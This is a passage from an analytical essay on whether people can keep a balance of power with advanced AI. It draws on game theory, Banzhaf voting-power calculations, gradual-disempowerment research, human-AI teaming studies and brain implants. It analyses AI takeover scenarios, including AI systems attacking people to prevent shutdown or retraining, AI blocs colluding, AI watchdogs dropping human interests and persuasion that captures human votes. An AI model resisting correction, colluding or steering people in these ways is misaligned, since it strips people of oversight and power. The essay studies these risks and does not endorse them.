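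Allying with people also has drawbacks, because a system that shares its electricity with them and waits for their consent has fewer resources for competing and makes decisions more slowly. How much help it would need from people depends partly on how evenly matched the AI rivals are. Competition would favour the kind machines, as Brin predicts, if people's help outweighed these drawbacks. Otherwise, it would favour the machines that abandoned people first.

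People would also have to work out which machines were kind. If they could not follow the arguments, they would have to rely on advice from AI systems and decide which advice to trust. Jurors face a similar problem when two expert witnesses disagree about science. They manage partly because each side's lawyer challenges the other side's expert, which would not help much if both experts secretly worked for the same client. So the allies argument depends on the AI systems being real rivals. Even then, people might ignore kindness and side with whichever system looked strongest, as very weak states often do.

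The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, kept considerable independence in the first half of the eighteenth century by balancing between Britain and France, which both wanted their friendship. In 1763 France gave up nearly all its territory on the North American mainland. Britain then had much less reason to court the Haudenosaunee, who lost a good deal of their bargaining power. Rivalry between two much stronger powers had left room for them, but they had no way to keep that rivalry going.

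Brin hopes that enhancement will help people keep up with AI. His 2026 book has a chapter called "Human Augmentation ... With or Without AI?", and his 2022 lecture *Will Human Augmentation Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence...And Possibly Surpass It?* was about how people might keep pace with the minds they create. His *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* lists possible methods, from better nutrition and education to drugs, brain-computer links, longer lives and genetic changes.

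Some people, often autistic, have savant abilities such as extraordinary memory or skill at calculation. On the podcast, Brin also said that researchers should try to find out how to unlock these abilities in others. He suspects they would come with a drawback, because otherwise everyone would already have them. Goertzel answered that a person who could keep a thousand things in mind would still be far behind an AI system that could keep a billion.

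Goertzel's reply matters most if an AI system wants people for their thinking. If it wants the output of a power station, it will not care much how clever the operators are. Enhanced people might still be better allies because they would be harder to trick.

### Shared law

Security that depends on being a useful ally is precarious. Hanson thinks law could protect people who have nothing to offer either side. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. When choosing one, most would want to know whether they could earn a living, buy what they needed and be safe from theft and violence, rather than how its people had answered a survey about values.

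Hanson applies the same test to AI. As long as machines are not vastly more capable than people, he wants them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because that makes them useful partners. Once they are vastly more capable, people would be like pensioners who retire abroad, with few skills to sell but able to live on their property as long as the machines respected it. He thinks the machines would respect it if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, because a machine that robbed people would weaken a law that protected it from other machines.

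This requires less than Brin's argument does, because the machines needn't be kind and people needn't be able to tip the balance of power. But a law can protect some groups well and leave others out. Courts in the slave states of the United States enforced contracts and property rights among free people, and treated enslaved people as property. Free people kept trusting those courts despite what the law did to others. AI systems might just as easily keep laws that protect themselves and leave humans out.

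The line would be harder to draw in a population that included cyborgs, uploads and outdated AI systems as well as unenhanced people and the newest machines. An outdated system might defend people's property for fear that its own would be taken next. This is a reason to give people and some AI systems the same legal status, instead of writing a separate law for each.

### Trade as a reason for peace

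The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to protect people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider a situation in which people and highly capable AI systems have different goals and no law governs how they treat each other. People may want to switch the systems off or retrain them, and the systems may want to prevent this. Each side therefore has a reason to disable the other permanently before it is attacked.

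The table shows a simple version of the game. The first number in each pair is the payoff to people, and the second is the payoff to the AI systems. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

| People | AI systems | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Keep the peace | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Attack | Keep the peace | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Keep the peace | Attack | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
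| Attack | Attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept the peace.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. These economic rights would make trade possible, and a side that destroys its trading partner loses all the later gains. In the table, trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6, so a side that expects the other to stay peaceful no longer gains by attacking. A right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change the payoffs.

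Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (a payoff of 1 instead of 0), so mutual fear could start a war that neither side wants. Small, frequent deals might reduce that fear, because each side risks little in any one deal and can watch how the other behaves.

Peace also requires both sides to gain enough from trade. If trade adds an amount *g* to what one side gets from peace, that side will prefer peace to a surprise attack only if 3 + *g* is greater than 4, so *g* must be greater than 1. Even if people gained 50 from trading with AI systems, the systems would still prefer a surprise attack if they gained only 0.5.

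Comparative advantage is a well-known reason to expect that people and AI systems would both gain from trade. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery. AI systems might likewise buy people's work even if they could do all of it better. But the surgeon employs him because her own time is limited, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system. If that copy could do a day's typing for a dollar, employers would have little reason to pay a person much more than that, and the person might need twenty dollars a day to live. There would still be some gain from trade, but not enough to support the person or to deter an attack.

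### When AI systems no longer need people

The futurist writer Michael Anissimov, quoted in the Foresight Institute blog post *Mind Children*, thought Brin was being too anthropomorphic in assuming that AI systems would care about an invitation to join human society. Anissimov replied that people care about belonging because their ancestors evolved in social groups for millions of years. He argued that many possible minds would lack that motive, and that an AI system would have it only if engineers studied it carefully and built it in.

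The Foresight Institute post accepts this but denies that it makes much difference. It argues that AI systems would join civilisation whether or not they were grateful for the invitation, because the advantages of belonging are so great that they would have "no other rational choice".

This is a good answer to the point about motives. A company with no feelings about the country where it does business may still obey the law there because doing so is profitable. But the post does not show that the civilisation would have to include people. AI systems could specialise, trade and settle disputes among themselves, and so get many of the advantages of civilisation without us. Brin's appeal to future AI systems has the same gap. He tells them that competitive societies invented AI and rigid hierarchies never did. Even if that persuades them to compete with one another, they could still exclude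 people.

The reply therefore fails once AI systems can both trade and enforce the law without people. If they could supply each other with everything they needed but still relied on human courts and police to enforce their agreements, people would have something to bargain with. If they could enforce agreements but still needed human workers, people would be valuable but not necessarily safe, since a party that controls enforcement can force others to work, as lords did with serfs.

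AI systems may start buying and selling independently of people quite early. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from Brin's 2026 book, mentions a forecast that within about ten years there might be a trillion AI agents with their own digital wallets, making payments without human oversight. The forecast comes from Paolo Ardoino, who has a commercial interest in it because his company, Tether, issues a digital currency that such agents could use. Even with wallets, the agents would still depend on people, who provide or control most of the electricity, chips and repairs they would need.

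Brin's scheme might bring forward the day when AI systems can enforce the law without people. The scheme is very attractive because AI systems could keep policing each other after they became too fast and clever for human regulators. But once the systems no longer need people to enforce the law, they may also stop enforcing it on people's behalf. For example, they might report frauds against pensioners at first but eventually report only frauds against each other. Brin says that the definition of bad behaviour would keep taking input from people, but the WIRED essay does not explain what would oblige the systems to follow it.

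People could oblige AI watchdogs to serve them by controlling the rewards. If people supply the memory and processing power that a successful informer receives, they can reward AI systems for exposing wrongs done to people. Madison did not want one department of government to depend on another for its pay, but here that kind of dependence would be useful, because watchdogs that relied on people for computing power would have a reason to serve them. However, many separate groups of people would have to control the supply. If one company supplied all the watchdogs, it would be like the lord of a castle, which is one of the futures Brin wanted to avoid.

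## How strong must the human side be to count?

To control what AI watchdogs earn, people need enough strength to keep that control. When the outcome depends on who allies with whom, influence is usually not proportional to strength. People with 4 per cent of the strength in a society might have a third of the influence or none at all, depending on how their rivals divide the other 96 per cent.

### Counting pivotal cases

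A party is pivotal when it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining. The Banzhaf index measures a party's power by how often it is pivotal. The index equals the number of winning coalitions that would lose if the party left, divided by the sum of these counts for all parties.

In an invented example, strength is measured in votes, and a coalition wins if it has more than half of 100. Two rival AI blocs have 48 votes each and people have 4. Nobody can win alone, but any pair can. Both members of a winning pair are pivotal, because the pair loses if either leaves. All three parties together also win, but then nobody is pivotal, because any two would still win without the third. Each party is therefore pivotal in two of the six pivotal cases, which gives people one third of the power, the same as a bloc twelve times as strong.

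If the AI systems are now divided into three blocs with 32 each, any two blocs have 64 and win without people. One bloc and people together have only 36 and lose. People are never pivotal, so their index is zero, although they are as strong as before.

If people gained strength while the three blocs remained equal, the people's index would stay at zero until their share reached 25. At 25, all four parties are equal, any three can win, and each has a quarter of the power. Just above 25, two blocs can no longer win by themselves, but people can win with any one bloc, so the people's index jumps to one half.

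| Strength of the AI blocs | Strength of people | People's share of the power |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 48 | 4 | one third |
| 51, 45 | 4 | none |
| 32, 32, 32 | 4 | none |
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 4 | one fifth |
| 25, 25, 25 | 25 | one quarter |
| 24, 24, 24 | 28 | one half |
| 96, acting as one | 4 | none |

People with 4 votes are powerless among three equal blocs but regain some power among four, because two blocs then have only 48 votes and people can give them a majority. People therefore benefit from a close contest among AI systems, which more competition does not always produce. If the blocs collude, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, people have no power.

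### What a small gain in strength would buy

If enhancement raised people's votes from 4 to 24 among three equal AI blocs, people would gain no power. A further increase to 26 would give them half of all the power. Among two equal AI blocs, people would have one third of the power with either 4 or 8 votes.

The extra votes would still give people some protection if one AI bloc became stronger than the other. With two blocs, people stay pivotal as long as the stronger bloc's lead over the weaker one is no larger than people's strength. A lead of 6 votes would shut people out if they had 4 votes, but not if they had 8. So enhancement could be worth having even when it leaves the index unchanged, because AI systems are unlikely to stay evenly matched for long. Aiming for a particular threshold would be very hard, however, because nobody can measure the strength of people and AI systems to the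 nearest percentage point.

Changing the number of votes needed to win can do more for the human side than enhancement can. Banzhaf's own example was the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York, whose members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. A measure needed 19 votes to pass. The two largest members had only 18 between them, so a member with a single vote could sometimes decide the matter. Banzhaf mistakenly thought 16 votes were enough, which would have left the three smallest members with no power.

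Requiring two thirds of the votes to win would also help people if there were three AI blocs with 32 votes each and people had 4. Two blocs would fall short with 64 votes, and people's 4 would be enough to complete the majority. People would then have a quarter of the power, which would take 25 of the 100 votes under simple majority rule.

A voting rule works only if the parties obey it. Where no law binds them, there is a similar effect if defence is easier than attack, because an attacker then needs much more than half of the total strength to win. Better locks, vaccines and computer security might therefore improve people's bargaining position as much as enhancing their brains would.

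### What the votes leave out

The index counts every coalition equally, as if each party voted at random, but real parties vote according to their interests. If the two blocs of 48 agree on nine questions out of ten, people's votes matter only on the tenth. AI systems with similar training might agree on nearly everything, perhaps most readily on how much land or electricity to leave for people.

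The index also does not account for speed. Two AI systems might negotiate a deal in a second, while people would need weeks to debate whether to join one side. By then the stronger bloc could have made the decision irreversible.

Persuasion is perhaps the most serious omission. If one bloc of 48 can reliably persuade people to vote with it, it controls 52 votes and wins every time, even though people still cast the deciding votes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one way a person can lose power to an AI adviser. It compares what the person could have achieved without the adviser with what they achieve while relying on it, and judges both by the person's original goals. The person's goals stay the same in the model, so it does not cover an adviser that changes what a person wants, which might be harder to notice.

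A population that asks its AI systems how to vote is not really a separate party in a balance of power, and there is some evidence that people already defer to AI advisers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with AI assistants on a large scale. They found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving users' values, and that some users appeared to follow the scripts word for word. Some users treated the assistant as an authority figure. Conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time in the feedback data, though they could not be sure why. These were private decisions, so they are weak evidence about how people would behave as a political force.

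A coalition also has to enforce its victory. If people and the weaker bloc outvote the stronger one, but the stronger bloc runs the police and the electricity grid, it can ignore the result.

Finally, AI systems can copy themselves. If one of the two blocs doubled in size, it would have 96 votes against the other's 48 and people's 4, and could win alone. People can't increase their numbers as quickly, since a child takes about twenty years to grow up.

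### The power of being needed

People can also have power because others need what they supply. Suppose the three AI blocs of 32 cannot keep their power stations running without human workers, so no coalition can win unless people join it. People's index then rises from zero to two fifths, and each bloc has one fifth. Collusion among all the blocs leaves people with no power when they rely on votes, but here they would still have half, because neither side can do anything without the other.

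*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of dependence is a large part of why modern societies serve people as well as they do. People influence society deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also influence it without trying, because economies, cultures and states have always depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it. They fear that AI will remove it gradually, without a coup or any AI system setting out to seize power.

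People are the economy's main workers and its main customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have money mainly because they do useful work themselves. If AI systems did nearly all the work, wages would no longer connect what the economy produces with what people want. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could replace strikers with software.

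Companies would have strong reasons to make this change even if their managers liked people. A company that kept a person checking every decision would lose business to one that did not. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI might soon make worthless, and less skilled people would be easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection in which wages rise at first, as people concentrate on tasks machines cannot do, and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe.

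Culture depends on people to hold ideas and pass them on. Some ideas spread even though they harm the people who hold them, but this harm has been limited because a group with a sufficiently destructive culture tends to die out or lose to its rivals. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect whose beliefs he summarised as no violence and no sex. AI systems could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas among themselves, because an ideology hostile to people could then persist without any people to hold it.

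An AI system's personality has already spread in this way on a small scale. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody and hostile. Users published their conversations with it, which ended up in the data that companies used to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make an unrelated model from another company behave like Sydney. This did little harm, and people did most of the copying, but it shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another without anyone intending it.

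States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also has to avoid giving orders that its soldiers would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI companies to present-day rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. An army of AI systems might not refuse orders, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it started.

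These losses could reinforce one another. A government might try to make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people's economic security depend more on their political influence, which is weakening for separate reasons.

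Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, and may be richer than ever, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, energy or land because AI systems can outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it, and notes that dependence on AI does not always lead to disempowerment.

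### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The economist Tyler Cowen found the argument clever but unconvincing. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* makes a similar point, that the argument relies on institutions serving people well enough today that people can correct them. If they don't, proposals to preserve the present arrangement may fail.

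Duvenaud accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that people's control over their governments is already weak, and that Western governments have treated people well for the last two or three centuries mainly because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Weak control adds to his worry, because people have less to fall back on when nobody needs their labour.

A more damaging objection comes from Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group stage a coup. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. Wages would disappear, but people would still own the companies and the machines. People could tax any money AI systems earned for themselves. They would also remain the main customers for films, news and advice,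 so AI systems that made these would still have to please them. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

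Duvenaud replies that owning things may not be enough. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections, yet new industrialists created most of the new wealth and gradually took over. People who own shares in an economy they don't understand or help run are in a similar position. Duvenaud also thinks good advice might not save people, because they can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as in 1914. And governments might not let citizens have AI advisers that are good at organising opposition.

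Davidson also tried to construct the most plausible version of the argument. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several competing parts of the world. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so companies sell more of those. People who want truthful systems deploy less AI, and their share of wealth shrinks. Nobody seizes power in this scenario, but it depends on AI systems staying slightly untrustworthy for a long time. Davidson doubts they would, since people could use millions of AI systems to find and fix the problem.

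His main objection seems right to me only as a claim about humanity as a whole, and it offers little comfort to most people.

If a few hundred owners and officials control all the AI systems, they still have power, but an ordinary person has no more than if the systems controlled themselves. A balance of power that protected everyone would have to include many separate groups of people.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, relies on politics to prevent the worst outcomes, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is enough only if governments still have to respond to voters once they can manage without them. People could also lose the ability to use their powers. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) describes a chain in which people hand decisions to AI because AI is more efficient,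 lose the skill through lack of practice, and then find it harder to resist handing over more.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but not the public reaction that might stop the process. People who expect to lose their jobs or their influence may organise, strike or vote for a ban long before AI systems can replace them. He is surely right that some people would act, but they have to do so while they still have leverage. A general strike would stop most of the economy in 2026 but would have no effect after full automation, when production would no longer depend on human workers.

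### Weaker groups that kept power, and some that lost it

West Germany's Free Democrats are almost a textbook case of the Banzhaf index. From 1961 to 1983 they were the only small party in a parliament with two large political groups. In 1969 they won only 5.8 per cent of the vote but decided which large group would govern, and in 1982 they changed sides and brought down the chancellor. Their votes mattered only while the large groups were rivals, however, and from 1966 to 1969 those groups governed together without the Free Democrats.

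Small states have had similar experiences. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent in the late nineteenth century while Britain and France colonised its neighbours, partly because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. It still had to give up territory to both. Russia, Prussia and Austria instead agreed to divide Poland between them, and by 1795 nothing was left of it. Poland also shows that a veto can be dangerous. Any member of its parliament could block a law, and foreign powers paid members to do so, which helped keep the country too weak to defend itself. If AI systems could bribe or persuade a few people who held a veto, the systems could use it against everyone else.

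Constitutions can protect weak parties for a long time if those with power uphold them. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and California has nearly 40 million, but each has two seats in the United States Senate, and the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal representation without its consent. This protection lasts because courts, officials and the larger states accept the Constitution as a whole. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibited racial restrictions on voting, but after the federal government stopped enforcing it in the South, white officials and mobs kept most Black citizens there from voting for generations.

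Southern landowners depended heavily on Black workers throughout that time, but this did not protect the workers' political rights. People have power over those who need them only if they can withhold what they supply. The Black Death made workers scarce across much of Europe. In England, wages rose despite laws to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, lords tied peasants more firmly to the land over the following centuries. Historians still argue about the reasons, but it clearly mattered whether workers could leave or refuse to work.

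A group can also lose its power and still live well. British monarchs keep a formal right to refuse new laws, but none has used it since 1708. The House of Lords lost most of its veto in 1911, and many aristocratic families remained rich. But they lived under laws that protected everyone's property, and the people who replaced them had the same basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues use a less comfortable comparison, with Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their cultures are producing more art and have wider connections than before, but remain marginal in the states that surround them.

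Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. This does not refute the fear about rentier states, because Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Its example supports building strong institutions before the new wealth arrives, but it does not show how a state would treat citizens it did not need at all.

### Could enhancement keep people needed?

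Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI systems' autonomy, taxing AI revenue and improving democratic procedures. They do not list implants, genetic changes or uploading among their remedies. Their proposal closest to enhancement is AI delegates that would represent people's interests at a speed people cannot match. They also ask how to tell when AI adds to people's abilities and when it displaces their influence, but leave the question open.

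In their one discussion of uploads, they cite Robin Hanson's discouraging picture of an economy of uploaded people that runs too fast for anyone else to compete. Most of its inhabitants are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Descendants of humanity would still be needed in that economy, but most people alive today would not.

80,000 Hours asked Duvenaud about the view that people will eventually have to hand over control, even if they try to augment themselves. He replied that human values should always rule, but a good future would probably involve handing most decisions to AI. He would want people to approve of the results whenever the AI asked them. This arrangement falls short of a balance of power unless people can also act when they disapprove.

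In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) are more hopeful about enhancement, at least for a while. They want companies to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, including augmented reality and non-surgical brain-computer interfaces. If people working with AI can do things that AI cannot do alone, states and companies will have a reason to invest in people. They do not claim this would last, but they want it to give people time to acquire a stake in the AI economy and strengthen their institutions. After that, their plan relies on ownership and on AI systems that serve individual users.

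They expected to have at least a few years, partly because they thought AI systems would need almost seven more years to complete month-long tasks reliably. AI has improved faster than that, so there is probably less time. Enhancement would also have to do more than make people smarter. A brain implant that doubled someone's working speed would not make her needed if an AI system could do the same job for less than she spends on food.

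Drago and Laine think that states and companies would still have a reason to invest in people even if only a small fraction remained economically useful, because investing would help cultivate exceptional talent. This might explain why a state would pay for schools and tests, but it is a much weaker reason to look after people who failed the tests or were too old to take them. If enhancement could reliably produce the few people a state needed, the state would have even less reason to invest in everyone else.

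## Can AI tools and brain implants let people keep pace?

Drago and Laine hope that a person working with AI can do things that AI cannot do alone. The oldest evidence on this comes from chess, where people began to play in teams with computers soon after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue.

### Mixed teams in chess

In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted grandmasters, computers and teams that combined people with computers. The teams beat the lone grandmasters and, according to Case, also beat the lone computers. The winners were two American amateurs who ran several ordinary programs at once and had become very good at judging which one's move to play. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for working with machines could beat strong players with a bad one.

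Case attributed the result to the partners' different strengths. Grandmasters were good at long-term strategy, and programs could look ahead through millions of moves. Case also hoped that people would always keep some advantage, and cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem from machine learning, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. But nearly all of those problems are patternless and nobody needs to solve them, so one method could still beat people at every problem they care about.

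In chess, teams of humans and programs had an advantage over programs alone for perhaps 15 years after computers overtook the world champion. By the late 2010s, programs had become so strong at both strategy and calculation that a player who overruled one was usually making a mistake. Correspondence players are still allowed to consult programs for days before each move, but nearly all their top-level games end in draws. Mixed teams might keep their advantage longer in work that has no fixed rules or agreed way of winning, or lose it sooner if AI systems improve faster than chess programs did.

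### Teams in experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same advantage in other kinds of work. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They put the 370 results on a common scale by dividing each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

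On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 on this scale, a fairly large gain. They did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23, a small but statistically significant loss. Judged only by the scores, it would have been better to give the whole job to the stronger partner.

When people were better than the AI system at a task, the team beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI system was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from an earlier study that used the same design for both tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system again 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the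 final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion. They suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the suggestion, and that people who are bad at it don't. Telling people how confident the AI system was, or why it had made its suggestion, had no significant effect.

The kind of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. Few experiments had tested creative work, so the gain could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably wasn't. Only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI system beforehand, too few to draw conclusions from their slightly positive results.

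Nearly all these experiments predate the general use of language models, but later trials show a similar pattern. In 2025 Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those with conventional resources scored 75 per cent. Those who worked with a language model designed for collaboration scored 82 or 85 per cent, depending on whether the clinician or the model gave an opinion first. The model alone scored 90 per cent, though its lead over the teams was not statistically significant. In a trial published in 2026, Bean and colleagues asked about 1,300 members of the public to work out what was wrong in short medical scenarios. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third, no better than people who relied on whatever they normally used at home. Some of those using the models left out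 important details, and others did not recognise the right answer when they saw it.

The research organisation METR found in 2025 that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it concluded in early 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up, but it could not say reliably by how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. Neither experiment tested whether AI would have done better without the developers.

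AI systems have improved considerably since the models in all these trials, so more tasks are likely to resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. It could still be right to leave the final decision with a person. Human control lowered accuracy by four percentage points in the hotel example, and a society might willingly accept that loss in a court or a ministry. A company would find the loss harder to accept if its rivals no longer did. The review also left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, and Drago and Laine's hope would have to come true in those tasks.

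### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous writer called janus tried to make the division of labour explicit. They wanted to speed up research on AI safety without handing it to autonomous AI agents. Their "cyborgs" are people with no built-in technology who have become unusually skilled at working with a language model through a keyboard and screen.

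The proposal relied on a model trained only to predict text. The model had read far more than any person and could keep producing varied ideas, but it soon lost coherence and had no stable aims. The user therefore supplied the goals and the long-term plan, remembered what they had already tried, and judged what was worth keeping. In a program called Loom, the model wrote several continuations of a text. The user picked one, perhaps edited it, and asked for more, building a tree of alternative texts.

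Kees and janus thought this was safer than building an AI researcher because the most dangerous ability, pursuing a goal over a long period, stayed with the human. They also admitted that the same methods could help people build more powerful AI. A bigger problem is that companies have since trained their models to plan and to work alone for hours. People can still insist on doing the planning themselves, but the system can now plan without them, and they will often be slower than people who let it.

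### The case for a direct link

Some technologists think keyboards and screens make it harder for people to keep pace with AI. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and in 2018 he said its long-term purpose was to let people live in symbiosis with AI. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his explanation: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." On this view, a person's thoughts are fast and rich, and the body is a bottleneck between them and the computer.

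Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a more political reason for merging with AI in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He expected conflict between any two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, so he thought people and AI should become one team whose members cared about one another. He called a merge probably the best-case scenario. It could mean electrodes in the brain or a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones and social media were steering what people did and felt.

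Altman later helped found Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. To avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue, the company plans to use molecules that interact with neurons, and to send and receive signals by methods such as ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. If this worked, healthy people might be much more willing to use it than an implant that requires surgery. The company announced a long research programme but no usable device.

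In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues that brain-computer interfaces could help people keep control of AI. He reasons that if a person gives feedback at every step of a decision, there is less temptation to leave the high-level planning to AI and less chance that the AI does something nobody wanted. This is tedious with existing tools, because the person has to read the output, think and type a reply. A brain-computer interface could shorten that loop from seconds to milliseconds. He saw such interfaces as a first stage, possibly followed by mind uploading. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said he suspected that merging with AI was a vain hope.

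### Implants in late 2026

Neuralink's implant is about the size of a large coin and sits in the skull. A surgical robot pushes fine threads from it into the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads detect neurons firing while the person tries to move a hand, and software translates the pattern into cursor movements. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements up to October 2026, reports 21 participants by late January, in trials across the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All had severe paralysis or a similar disability. No health authority had approved the implant for general use.

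The benefits for these people are large. One participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes another, Nick, who has fed himself with a robotic arm. Some participants have typed 40 words a minute by imagining the movements of ten fingers. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a separate project in which a person with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute on an imagined keyboard and got only 1.6 per cent of the words wrong.

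Engineers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square out of 1,024 conveys ten bits. On 2 October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second and claimed that most able-bodied people perform worse than this. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) reported the announcement and noted that nobody had independently checked the comparison.

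The comparison depends on the test. Neuralink puts an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a study of a headband that needs no surgery, reports only 4.78 to 6.37 bits per second for mouse users. The headband reached less than half a bit per second, which may explain why companies still put electrodes inside the skull.

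Neuralink reported in the same announcement that some users now spend ten minutes a week, instead of ten minutes a day, retraining the software that interprets their implant's signals. Users have to keep retraining it because the signals drift, and Neuralink cut the time with a new model trained on more than 50,000 hours of recordings. This result is less striking but may matter more. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, thinks it has become more interesting to ask whether an implant works every day without constant correction than whether it works at all.

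### Risks, and the gap between restoring and enhancing

Opening the skull can cause bleeding or infection, and the implant can fail. In Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, many of the electrode threads pulled out of the brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes were still working. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and the company reports no serious harm from the device. These are the company's own figures for a small group, and only three of the participants had received their implants before 2025.

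Nobody knows how well these devices will work after several decades. Paradromics, a rival company, announced in October 2026 that its electrodes had recorded stable signals in two sheep for more than four years. A healthy 25-year-old who wanted an implant for life would need either one that lasted more than ten times as long or further operations.

Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that more electrodes also mean more damage, because each thread displaces some brain tissue. To avoid this, the patent, issued in November 2026, proposes placing neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the brain. The neurons would grow into the brain, and a camera or electrodes would read their activity. A patent does not show that a method works in people.

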